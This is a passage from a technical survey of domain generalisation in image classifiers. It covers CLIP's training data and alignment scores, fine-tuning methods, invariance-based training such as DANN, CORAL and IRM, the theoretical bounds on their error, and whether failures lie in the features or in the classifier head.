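LAION-Natural is a set of 57 million natural images taken from LAION-200M, a version of OpenCLIP's 400-million-image training set with near-duplicates removed. Classifiers selected the images after training on 19,000 LAION-200M images that were labelled by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images kept the fine texture of real objects, while renditions had flat or simplified texture, as most sketches, paintings and clipart do. Anything in between was ambiguous. The classifiers used thresholds chosen so that about 98% of the images they accepted would be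 correctly labelled, and they also found 16 million renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained new CLIP models (ViT-B/32) on 57 million images each. The table shows the models' zero-shot accuracy on test sets from which the researchers had also removed images of the wrong kind. The rendition column gives average accuracy over seven test sets, five of which are DomainNet's clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw and sketch domains.

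| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The random sample probably contained only 5 to 8 million renditions, so a fairly small share was enough to produce the higher accuracy. On most of the rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the one trained on the random sample. This ratio stayed much the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so adding more natural images alone would probably not close the gap.

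The strict filter also discarded ambiguous images, such as collages, which might have helped with drawings. Their removal doesn't explain the result, because the training set in the middle row also lacks them and still does well. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each set, so if some classes occur mostly as drawings on the web, removing drawings also removes examples of those classes.

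The 17.8% is still far above random guessing, so the model learned something from photographs that carries over to drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The same explanation does not apply to the 2020 ResNet-50. Only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions by the same classifiers' estimate, compared with about 14% of LAION-200M. Removing the non-natural images from ImageNet did not clearly change a ResNet-50's accuracy on drawings. The 2020 model's 79.1% accuracy on PACS sketches must therefore come mostly from training on photographs and on the other drawn domains in PACS.

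Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of other drawing styles from the effect of the target style. They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and added DomainNet's drawn domains in different combinations. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches was:

- 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs
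- 30.1% after adding clipart, paintings, infographics and doodles
- 44.3% after also adding sketches of the tested classes

Training on other styles closed slightly less than half the gap between the first and last figures. So a varied training set helps with a style it lacks, but examples of that style help more.

Doodles were an exception, because accuracy on them stayed very low however varied the other styles were. Kempf and colleagues also trained a model on doodles of only some classes, along with images of the remaining classes in every other style. It correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from the classes whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7% from the remaining classes. They suspected that captions such as "a quickdraw of a dog" had taught the model to treat doodles as a separate group. But when they removed all mention of style from the captions, accuracy on doodles of the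 remaining classes fell to 0.7%.

Their explanation is that the network processes doodles separately, so what it learns about dogs from clipart doesn't help it recognise a doodle of one. In the network's middle layers, a doodle of a dog and a clipart dog shared fewer of their most important neurons than dogs in two other styles usually did. This fits the very low accuracy on quickdraw in DomainNet, but the measured difference in overlap is modest, and it could be a result of the failure as much as its cause.

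### Which images the network had already learned

An experiment on training data shows which styles matter, but it can't show which individual images a network has learned to recognise. Teterwak and colleagues measured this with the match score from their check for wrong labels, which they call the alignment score. It builds on the way CLIP learns. Take a batch of $B$ images with vectors $v_i$ and captions with vectors $u_i$. One half of the training loss, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, define it, is

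$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close matches. The other half swaps images and captions. The loss falls when an image's vector is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

For an image $x$ of class $y$, the alignment score is the cosine similarity

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot t_y}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert t_y\rVert},$$

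where $\phi$ is the image encoder before any fine-tuning and $t_y$ is the text vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The alignment hypothesis of Teterwak and colleagues is that a model fine-tuned on the source domains will do well on target images with a high score and badly on those with a low one.

They discarded the images scoring below 0.15 and the few above 0.40, which often had the class name written in the picture. They split the rest at 0.21, where the accuracy of fine-tuned models began to rise steeply, though they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat subjective. Each cell below gives the accuracy on well-aligned images, then on poorly aligned ones.

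| | Zero-shot | ERM | CLIPood | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 98.5 / 81.4 | 87.1 / 76.9 | 97.7 / 87.2 | 97.8 / 92.9 |
| VLCS | 95.9 / 80.2 | 85.3 / 76.4 | 92.5 / 80.7 | 93.8 / 92.4 |
| OfficeHome | 88.9 / 48.1 | 78.1 / 42.9 | 90.9 / 63.9 | 88.5 / 61.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 36.8 / 4.5 | 42.0 / 16.5 | 63.5 / 19.9 | 93.4 / 83.2 |
| DomainNet | 74.9 / 26.3 | 63.1 / 22.3 | 78.9 / 33.9 | 81.6 / 48.8 |
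| Mean | 79.0 / 48.1 | 71.1 / 47.0 | 84.7 / 57.1 | 91.0 / 75.8 |

CLIPood's average accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images than on the well-aligned ones, where it comes within three points of the target-trained model on every dataset except TerraIncognita. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly use what the network learned in pretraining, and learn few new features that work in other domains.

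TerraIncognita fits this account badly. About nine tenths of its images count as well aligned, judging by how the two groups' scores combine into the overall score. CLIPood trails the target-trained model by 30 points on these images, which accounts for about 26 of the 34 points of transfer loss. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be the well-aligned images' lower average alignment score, about 0.26 compared with 0.28 on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. But DomainNet's average is about as low, and CLIPood trails by only 2.7 points there.

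### Similar images in the pretraining data

A simpler idea is that a network does well on images that resemble its pretraining images. To test this, Teterwak and colleagues searched OpenCLIP's 400 million training images for the nearest neighbour of each target image. The training set contained exact copies of some target images.

Splitting the datasets by how similar each image was to its nearest neighbour produced an average accuracy difference of about 6 points, far less than splitting by alignment score. Accuracy was 97.2% on the more similar images and 95.6% on the less similar ones in PACS, 86.8% and 78.3% in OfficeHome, 61.4% and 55.3% in DomainNet, and 60.6% and 42.9% in TerraIncognita. In VLCS, accuracy was higher on the less similar images, at 77.4% compared with 74.8%. Combining the two scores predicted accuracy no better than alignment alone.

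Pretraining images may still matter. A similar image may have had a useless caption, such as a file name, which would have given the network little chance to learn what the image shows. Similarity to one nearest neighbour also does not show whether the training set contained thousands of other drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that an earlier attempt to remove near-copies of test images had left at least 11 million renditions in the training data, which may explain why accuracy barely fell in that experiment.

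### How much the alignment score explains

The contest between the two scores is also unfair, because only the alignment score uses the correct label. Zero-shot CLIP is right when

$$s(x,y) > s(x,k)\quad\text{for every other class } k.$$

Images with a high alignment score are mostly ones that the pretrained model already classifies correctly, so it's not surprising that a lightly fine-tuned version still gets them right. In another test, Teterwak and colleagues replaced the score with the probability that zero-shot CLIP gives to the correct class. That probability also predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on OfficeHome and DomainNet, but on a different scale for each dataset.

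A high alignment score does not guarantee that zero-shot CLIP will classify an image correctly. On TerraIncognita, it is right on only 36.8% of the well-aligned images. A blurred bobcat, for example, may match "bobcat" well enough to pass the 0.21 threshold but match "cat" or "coyote" better.

A low score can also have causes that have little to do with pretraining, such as wrong labels, small objects or crowded scenes. The 0.15 cut-off did not remove all the wrong labels. Among the hand-checked TerraIncognita images that scored between 0.15 and 0.20, 23% were mislabelled, about twice the share in DomainNet and OfficeHome. No method should be expected to predict those wrong labels. Images with small objects or crowded scenes are hard for most networks.

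Two results support this. First, the target-trained model also does much worse on OfficeHome's poorly aligned images (61.9% against 88.5%), and CLIPood is slightly ahead of it in both groups. The poorly aligned images are therefore hard, but CLIPood is no less accurate on them for not having trained on the target domain. The second result comes from DINOv2, which learned without any text. Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned it with MIRO + MPA and tested it on the same groups, which they had defined with OpenCLIP's scores. It scored 87.4% and 58.9% on OfficeHome, close to OpenCLIP's 90.7% and 60.0%. They attribute the agreement to similar pretraining data, since both networks learned from images collected on the web. The agreement could equally mean that the low-scoring images are difficult or mislabelled.

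A more direct question is how often fine-tuning corrects the mistakes of zero-shot CLIP. Teterwak and colleagues counted this for CLIPood on PACS:

| | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot mistakes that CLIPood corrected | 70 of 211 | 62 of 160 |
| Correct answers that CLIPood lost | 179 of 8,410 | 15 of 905 |

CLIPood corrected 33% of the mistakes in the well-aligned group and 39% in the other, and it lost about 2% of the correct answers in both. Fine-tuning therefore had a similar effect on both groups, which differ mainly in how many images the model classified correctly beforehand. On PACS, at least, the alignment score seems to add little information beyond zero-shot accuracy.

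Despite these objections, the broader conclusion that accuracy after fine-tuning depends heavily on what the network learned in pretraining still holds for PACS, OfficeHome and most of DomainNet. It is less convincing for TerraIncognita, where fine-tuning with CLIPood raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.5%. The model must have learned something useful from the source cameras' images, even if part of it was only how common each animal is.

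### Why plain fine-tuning can lower accuracy

Averaged over the five datasets, OpenCLIP scored 71.5% zero-shot and 65.5% after ERM fine-tuning. The ERM loss depends only on the network's outputs for source images. If a feature matters for recognising sketches but not for photographs, paintings or cartoons, training on those three can weaken or overwrite it without raising the loss. With millions of weights and a few thousand source images, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and most of them don't preserve what the network learned earlier.

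A new classifier head can add to the damage because it starts with random weights. Its early errors are a poor measure of the features, but training still adjusts the feature extractor in response to them. One remedy, LP-FT, trains the head alone first, then the whole network. The table compares LP-FT with other ways of limiting the changes, all tested by Teterwak and colleagues.

| Method | How it limits changes to the network | Mean accuracy |
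|---|---|---|
| ERM | no limit | 65.5 |
| LP-FT | trains the head first | 66.3 |
| Attention tuning | trains only the attention layers | 72.7 |
| MPA | averages weights over training | 73.6 |
| MIRO | keeps features close to CLIP's | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's | 78.1 |

Training the head first added only 0.8 points, so the random head is probably a small part of the problem in these experiments. The methods that restrict or average changes to the network itself gained at least seven points over ERM.

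ERM raised accuracy only on TerraIncognita, from 33.2% to 39.0%. Zero-shot CLIP classified these images poorly, which left more room for improvement. But ERM seems to have damaged CLIP's features here too, because MIRO, which trains on the same images while keeping the features close to CLIP's, reached 54.3%. CLIP's features were evidently useful for camera-trap images, even though matching them with class names worked badly.

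Fine-tuning doesn't always make CLIP forget, though some common recipes do. In Gan and Wei's experiments with OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuning with ERM raised average accuracy from 70.2% to 76.7%. Gan and Wei keep the text encoder frozen and use its class-name vectors in place of a new head, so training starts from a classifier that already works. This may partly explain the different result, but the pretrained weights and other settings also differ, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

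### The same method on different networks

Comparisons between old and new networks usually involve different training methods as well. Lyou and colleagues avoid this by applying their own method to several networks. The method pulls image features towards CLIP's text vectors for the class names.

| Network and pretraining | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
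| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 59.9 | 58.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 94.1 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 98.5 | 89.0 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

Replacing the ImageNet ResNet-50 with CLIP raises accuracy by 1.6 points on PACS and 17.5 on DomainNet. The last two rows compare ViT-B/16 networks with the same design, so they come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. CLIP's pretraining adds 3 to 7 points on every dataset except TerraIncognita, where it adds 13.

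The 96.9% on PACS is the most surprising figure, because ImageNet contains so few drawings. The best other method in the comparison reached 89.4% with the same network. The class-name vectors bring in some of CLIP's knowledge, but random vectors worked nearly as well on PACS (95.5%). This suggests that a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet already had most of the features it needed for PACS, or could learn them from three source styles, and that earlier methods failed to bring them out. On DomainNet, random vectors lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 36.4%, so knowing how the classes relate seems to matter much more when there are 345 of them.

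The baselines in this comparison call for some caution. When only the head of a ResNet-50 is trained on PACS, Lyou and colleagues report 86.2% accuracy, while *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* reports 67.3%. Different ImageNet weights or settings could be responsible, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain when the features are supposed to be fixed.

Other recent methods have gained much less from the same CLIP network. Gan and Wei report average accuracies of 78.6% for CLIPood (2023) and 79.4% for their own 2026 method, which reaches only 21.3% on DomainNet's doodles.

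## Why training for invariance has not closed the gaps

Methods that train for invariance use the domain labels that ERM ignores. They add a penalty to the ERM loss so the network favours features that behave the same way in every source domain. If those features also behaved the same way in the target domain, the transfer loss would shrink.

### What the methods minimise

DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, adds a second classifier $g$ that learns to predict an image's domain from its feature vector. If image $x_i$ has class $y_i$ and comes from domain $d_i$, the objective is

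$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{g}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(g(\phi(x_i)),d_i\big)\Big].$$

Training the domain classifier $g$ lowers the domain loss, while training the feature extractor $\phi$ raises it and keeps the classes apart. Once $g$ can do no better than guess, the source domains have the same feature distribution, as far as a classifier like $g$ can detect. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matching counts relative to classification accuracy.

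CORAL, from Sun and Saenko (2016), compares simple statistics instead. Let $\mu_d$ be the mean feature vector of domain $d$ and $C_d$ its covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Apart from scaling constants, the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested adds this penalty to the ERM loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_{d'}\rVert_F^2\Big).$$

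Two domains can agree in all these statistics and still differ in other ways, so CORAL asks for less than DANN does.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets the feature distributions differ. It requires that one classifier head be the best possible head in every source domain. With $R_d$ for the average loss in domain $d$, the problem is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_d(\,\cdot\circ\phi) \text{ for every } d.$$

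If green ground appears with cows 95% of the time in one source domain and 60% in another, the best weight for "green ground" differs between them. A shared classifier head can therefore be optimal in both domains only if the feature extractor drops that feature.

This constraint is hard to enforce on a neural network. The usual version of IRM lets $\phi$ output the class scores directly, multiplies them by a single number $v$, and minimises

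$$\sum_d\Big[R_d(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{v}R_d(v\cdot\phi)\big|_{v=1}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the scores would lower the loss in any source domain.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained these accuracies in 2020 with source validation. The last column averages the five datasets.

| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
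|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 78.7 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 63.1 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 77.7 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 64.1 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 62.5 |

ERM's accuracy varies by 44.5 points across the five datasets, while the average accuracies of these four methods differ by at most 1.6 points. No method in the study beat ERM's overall average by more than a point. On TerraIncognita, where the transfer loss is largest, CORAL scored 46.4% and ERM 47.2%. That difference is within the noise, and it reversed when leave-one-domain-out cross-validation was used to choose the settings, with CORAL at 48.1% and ERM at 46.2%.

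A strong invariance penalty may lower accuracy even if the tuned method nearly ties with ERM, since tuning can pick a small $\lambda$ that leaves the method close to ERM. Instead of tuning, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* averages accuracy over several randomly drawn settings for ERM and for VREx, a relative of IRM that penalises differences between the losses of the source domains. VREx scored 57.6% on OfficeHome and 40.5% on TerraIncognita, against 65.8% and 46.2% for ERM. In the tuned results that Cho and colleagues collected from earlier work, VREx is within 0.3 points of ERM on both datasets. The studies differ in other ways too, but a badly chosen penalty can evidently lower accuracy by several points.

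Recent comparisons are no more favorable to these methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports average ResNet-50 accuracies over four datasets (all but VLCS) of 59.8% for ERM, 58.1% for CORAL, and 52.2% for both IRM and DANN. On TerraIncognita, CORAL is below ERM at all four cameras. IRM and DANN trail ERM by much more than they did in 2020, perhaps because of different tuning. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports IRM within half a point of ERM on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. Its own method, which adapts the assumed invariance to the data, gained 2 to 4 points on these datasets. The method showed no such advantage in a test that fine-tuned a whole ResNet-18 with PACS photographs as the target, although ImageNet pretraining leaves little to gain on photographs.

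Adding invariance training to stronger baselines has not helped either. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* reports that fine-tuning CLIP with DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. With Cho and colleagues' optimiser, GENIE, accuracy averaged 72.6% over the four datasets other than DomainNet, and adding CORAL lowered the average to 71.9%. The whole drop came from TerraIncognita, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 48.4%, while accuracy on the other three stayed level or rose slightly.

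### The error that matching does not control

The usual theoretical argument for matching features comes from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010). Fix a feature extractor, and let $\varepsilon_S(w)$ and $\varepsilon_T(w)$ be the error rates of a head $w$ on source and target images. Define

$$D=\sup_{w,w'}\big|P_S(w\neq w')-P_T(w\neq w')\big|,$$

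the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of heads disagree. (This is the covariate shift of *NICO++*, applied to features instead of images.) Then every head satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(w)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(w)+D+J,\qquad J=\min_{w^*}\big[\varepsilon_S(w^*)+\varepsilon_T(w^*)\big].$$

The last term, $J$, is the combined error of the best single head for both domains. The proof is short:

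1. Let $w^*$ be that best head. On the target, $w$ can be wrong only where $w^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(w)\le\varepsilon_T(w^*)+P_T(w\neq w^*)$.
2. By the definition of $D$, the heads disagree on the target at most $D$ more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $P_S(w\neq w^*)\le\varepsilon_S(w)+\varepsilon_S(w^*)$. Adding up gives the bound.

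Training on labelled source images lowers $\varepsilon_S$, and successful matching lowers $D$. Neither step ensures that $J$ stays low, because $J$ depends on the target's labels.

Matching can raise $J$. Suppose the sources are cartoons and sketches, the target is photographs, and some classes of fruit differ mainly in colour. A head that uses outline and colour might misclassify 5% of the cartoons and 5% of the photographs, which makes $J$ at most 10 points for that pair. Sketches have no colour, so training an extractor to give sketches and cartoons the same feature distribution can lead it to discard colour. If the best head using outlines alone misclassifies 30% of the cartoons and 30% of the photographs, $J$ rises to 60 points. Matching would then have to reduce $D$ by at least 50 points to keep the bound from rising.

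A worse case is possible when a method also matches the target's feature distribution, as in domain adaptation. The method could map target horses to where the source dogs are, and target dogs to where the source horses are. The source and target feature distributions would then be identical and the source error could be zero, but the classifier head would mislabel every horse and dog in the target.

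The target-trained CLIP model of Teterwak and colleagues gives a rough idea of how small $J$ can be. Its error rate on TerraIncognita was 7.6%, so its errors on an average pair of cameras add up to about 15 points. The same calculation gives about 59 points on DomainNet. Even if near-identical frames inflated the model's TerraIncognita accuracy somewhat, its low error shows that features exist that let one head work at all four cameras. But the model learned those features with images from the target camera, and matching features across the other three cameras may not produce the same ones.

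The bound only limits how large the target error can be. A larger $J$ removes a guarantee without proving that accuracy falls.

### Matched features and unequal class frequencies

Under label shift, where class proportions differ between domains, matching the feature distributions forces classification errors. Suppose coyotes make up 90% of the animals at one camera and 10% at another, and training has made the two cameras' feature distributions identical. The classification head then receives the same mix of feature vectors from each camera, so it must label the same share of images "coyote" at both.

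Let $q$ be that share. The error rate at the first camera is at least $|0.9-q|$. For example, if only half the images get the label "coyote", at least 40% of all images are coyotes with a wrong label. The error rate at the second camera is at least $|q-0.1|$. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 80 percentage points for any $q$, so a classifier that makes no errors at the first camera is wrong on at least 80% of images at the second.

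The same argument works for any number of classes. If class $k$ has share $q_k$ in one domain and $q'_k$ in the other, identical feature distributions imply

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\;\ge\;\frac12\sum_k|q_k-q'_k|.$$

Class proportions differ between domains even on PACS. According to Liu and colleagues' class counts, houses and people make up 43% of the photographs but only 6% of the sketches. If a model's features were distributed identically in photographs and sketches, its error rates on the two would therefore add up to at least 36.5 points. Zero-shot CLIP's add up to 12 points, so completely matching the features would give worse results than using CLIP without any training on PACS. On VLCS, the minimum for Caltech101 and SUN09 is 43 points, mainly because SUN09 has many more chairs and cars.

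Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a general bound that also covers incomplete matching, in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Write $p(y)$ for the class mix of a domain and $p(z)$ for its feature distribution. Then

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(p_S(y),p_T(y)\big)-d_{JS}\big(p_S(z),p_T(z)\big)\Big)^2,$$

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which (with base-2 logarithms) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Better matching shrinks the second distance and so raises the minimum error. If the class mixes are equal, the bound is zero and matching carries no such penalty.

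For the two coyote cameras, the distance between the class mixes is 0.73. If the features are identical, the bound gives $\tfrac12\times0.73^2\approx0.27$, or 27 points. This is much weaker than the 80 points from counting directly, but it also holds when the features do not match exactly.

Domain generalisation methods match features only across the source domains, so the conflict arises among them first. The network has to give up some accuracy on the sources or leave their features partly unmatched. The TerraIncognita cameras differ in class mix, so matching should reduce accuracy there. But DANN scored about a point above ERM on both TerraIncognita and VLCS in 2020, so its features were presumably far from fully matched. The theorem explains why complete matching would fail, but it does not show that label shift caused the small differences in the table.

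### From a few source domains to the next one

Even if a method matches features perfectly across the training domains, the match may not extend to unseen domains. Galstyan and colleagues tested this on a modified Colored MNIST in which every domain had its own random colour for each digit. Most methods, including ERM, made the training domains indistinguishable in the features, but the unseen domains remained easy to tell apart, and the error on them was usually above 80%.

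Four of the five datasets provide only three source domains, and DomainNet provides five. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) worked out how many source domains IRM needs in a simplified model. Some features have the same relation to the class in every domain, and $k$ others have a relation that changes between domains. With linear features and more than $k$ source domains, IRM recovers a classifier that ignores the changing features, except in degenerate cases.

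IRM can fail when at least as many features change between domains as there are source domains. Each source domain adds roughly one equation that a combination of the changing features must satisfy to look invariant. With at least as many features as equations, some combination satisfies them all by coincidence. That combination also helps predict the class in the source domains, so IRM reaches a lower loss by using it. In TerraIncognita, camera locations differ in at least five features (background, flash, distance, angle and vegetation), but there are only three source locations.

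A nonlinear network can also nearly minimise the IRM objective and still fail on a sufficiently different target, much as ERM does. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this by constructing a classifier that uses only the stable features near the source data and relies on the changing ones elsewhere. The objective is computed only on source data, so it barely penalises this reliance. They did not show that training finds such classifiers.

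Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, proved a limit that applies to every learning method. Suppose a method has $E$ source domains and unlimited images from each. In the worst case, its expected error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right).$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of distinct inputs in the worst-case example, $h$ measures how consistently the domains agree, and $c$ is a fixed constant. When the domains agree only weakly, the second term applies and halving the excess error takes four times as many domains; extra images from the same domains do not help.

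The worst case is harder than most image datasets because each of its domains has partly random labels, so the same input can belong to different classes in different domains. The theorem also gives no value for $c$, so it does not determine how many cameras TerraIncognita would need.

Wang, Wu and Zhang also trained classifiers with nine methods on Colored MNIST, using up to 192 source domains. Colour did not help predict the label in the target domain, and a classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy.

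| Source domains | 4 | 10 | 30 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| CORAL | 65.9 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| IRM | 55.0 | 66.9 | 71.1 | 72.9 |

More domains helped all three methods, but CORAL only caught up with ERM, and IRM stayed behind both throughout. The design favours ERM because the strength and direction of the link between colour and class were random for each domain. Over many domains these links largely cancel out, so colour stops being useful even to a network that ignores domain labels. All methods used default settings, which may also have hurt IRM.

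Adding source domains can lower accuracy when training strongly matches features across them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* proves that when features have exactly the same distribution within each class in every source domain, adding domains cannot increase the information those features carry about the class. It then tests CORAL on digits that vary in rotation and colour, with 3 to 17 source domains and a fixed total number of training images. With the weakest matching penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and was 69.4% with 17 domains. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8% with 17 domains.

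### Where invariance does help

Matching features separately within each class avoids the conflict with label shift. Liu and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

$$p(z\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid z)\,p(z)}{p(y)}.$$

If $p(y)$ and $p(y\mid z)$ are the same in two domains, matching $p(z)$ also matches $p(z\mid y)$, the distribution of features within each class. This is no longer guaranteed when the class proportions differ. Matching $p(z\mid y)$ directly allows for any class proportions. An image of a horse is then equally likely to be classified correctly in every domain, however common horses are there. Galstyan and colleagues proved that if this match includes the target domain and the source error is zero, the target error is also zero.

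They also found a case where training for invariance works. One method in their Colored MNIST experiment penalises any statistical dependence between features and domain within each class. With the penalty at the right strength, the features also matched on unseen domains, and the error there fell to 9%, the same as on the training domains.

On photographs and drawings, the evidence is much weaker. The class-conditional version of DANN averaged 62.6% over the five datasets in 2020, half a point below ordinary DANN, and was slightly worse on TerraIncognita (47.6% against 48.4%). If label shift were DANN's main problem, the class-conditional version should have done better. Conditioning on class is also harder on DomainNet, because any one training batch is missing most of the 345 classes.

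*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* isolates the effect of matching on PACS. Its network has several small expert modules and a router that sets how much each one contributes. The network scored 89.1% without matching and 87.1% with every class matched across all source domains. The full method, which matches only the domains that share an expert, scored 90.9%. Without two extra loss terms that make the router's choices confident and balanced, it scored 89.0%, so selective matching alone avoided the drop but did not raise accuracy.

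In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) pulled together the features of same-class images from different domains. Combined with stronger random alteration of the images, this raised accuracy on OfficeHome from 70.6% to 71.8%. Keeping the features close to those of the pretrained network, through two other loss terms, raised it to 73.1%, and using everything together gave 73.5%. Class-wise invariance therefore added only 0.4 points once the network retained what it had learned in pretraining.

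IRM's clearest success is on the original Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the class well in two domains but usually indicates the wrong class in the third. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters on the target domain, IRM averaged 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. The dataset suits IRM unusually well because colour is the only feature whose relation to the class changes, and two source domains are enough to reveal the change, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition requires. CORAL scored only 57.6%, and *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports the same weakness. This is probably because red and green are about equally common in every domain, so the overall feature distributions already match and CORAL has little to correct.

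When hyperparameters were chosen on the source domains, which favours networks that rely on colour, IRM lost its advantage over ERM (51.8% against 52.0%). On the five image datasets, IRM averaged 2.1 points below ERM even when hyperparameters were chosen on the target domain. This may be because four of these datasets contain little of the kind of change that IRM can detect, as Ye and colleagues found little or no correlation shift in them.

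## Whether the failure lies in the features or in the classifier head

Most invariance methods try to improve the feature extractor. If its features already separate the target classes, the classifier head is at fault, and changing the features may even do harm. Target accuracy alone doesn't show which part is at fault. A network that labels a sketched horse "dog" may have lost the features that distinguish the two animals, or its head may weight those features wrongly.

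### Refitting only the head

Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to separate the two in their 2022 experiment with a ResNet-50:

1. Fine-tune the network by ERM on the source domains, and keep the version with the best source-validation accuracy.
2. Freeze the feature extractor.
3. Fit a new linear head by logistic regression, using labelled images from every domain, including 80% of the target images.
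4. Test it on the other 20% of the target images.

Training a new head with target labels tests whether a suitable head exists for features learned without the target. If ERM had discarded the information that distinguishes the target classes, no new head could recover it. The test is not a usable method for unseen domains, because it needs those labels.

The new head improved accuracy by roughly 10 to 15% over normal testing, nearly as much as training the whole network on all domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ordinary features may already be good enough and that the bottleneck is finding a robust head. The gain was smaller, and absent on some domains, when the frozen features came straight from pretraining, so training on the source domains seems to add something useful.

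Iwasawa and Matsuo ran a similar experiment on VLCS in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (2021). They took a ResNet-50 trained by ERM on the source collections and fine-tuned it on the target. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.9% when they fine-tuned only the head and to 84.7% when they fine-tuned the whole network, so the head alone gave 85% of the gain. They found the same general tendency on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, and with several other networks, though the size of the gain varied.

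### Four parts of the error

Galstyan and colleagues make the distinction more precise with their four-part split. Take a trained network and keep its features fixed. Four error rates are then relevant:

- $a_0$, the network's error on the source domains
- $a_1$, the lowest target error that any head could reach if it only had to work on the target
- $a_2$, the target error of the head that works best on source and target domains together
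- $a_3$, the network's actual target error, with the head it learned from the sources

The actual error is the sum of four parts:

$$a_3 = a_0 + (a_1-a_0) + (a_2-a_1) + (a_3-a_2).$$

Suppose the four error rates are 5%, 12%, 18% and 40%.

| Part | What it measures | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | underfitting of the source domains | 5 |
| $a_1-a_0$ | target classes that no head can separate | 7 |
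| $a_2-a_1$ | lack of a common head for source and target | 6 |
| $a_3-a_2$ | a better common head exists, but training did not find it | 22 |

In this example, more than half of the error comes from the choice of head. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their new head on all domains, so its error estimates $a_2$, and their result means that the last part is large. Iwasawa and Matsuo fitted theirs to the target, which comes closer to estimating $a_1$. All the parts depend on the kind of head allowed. For example, two classes that only a nonlinear head could separate appear inseparable in a linear test.

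### Coloured digits and hospital images

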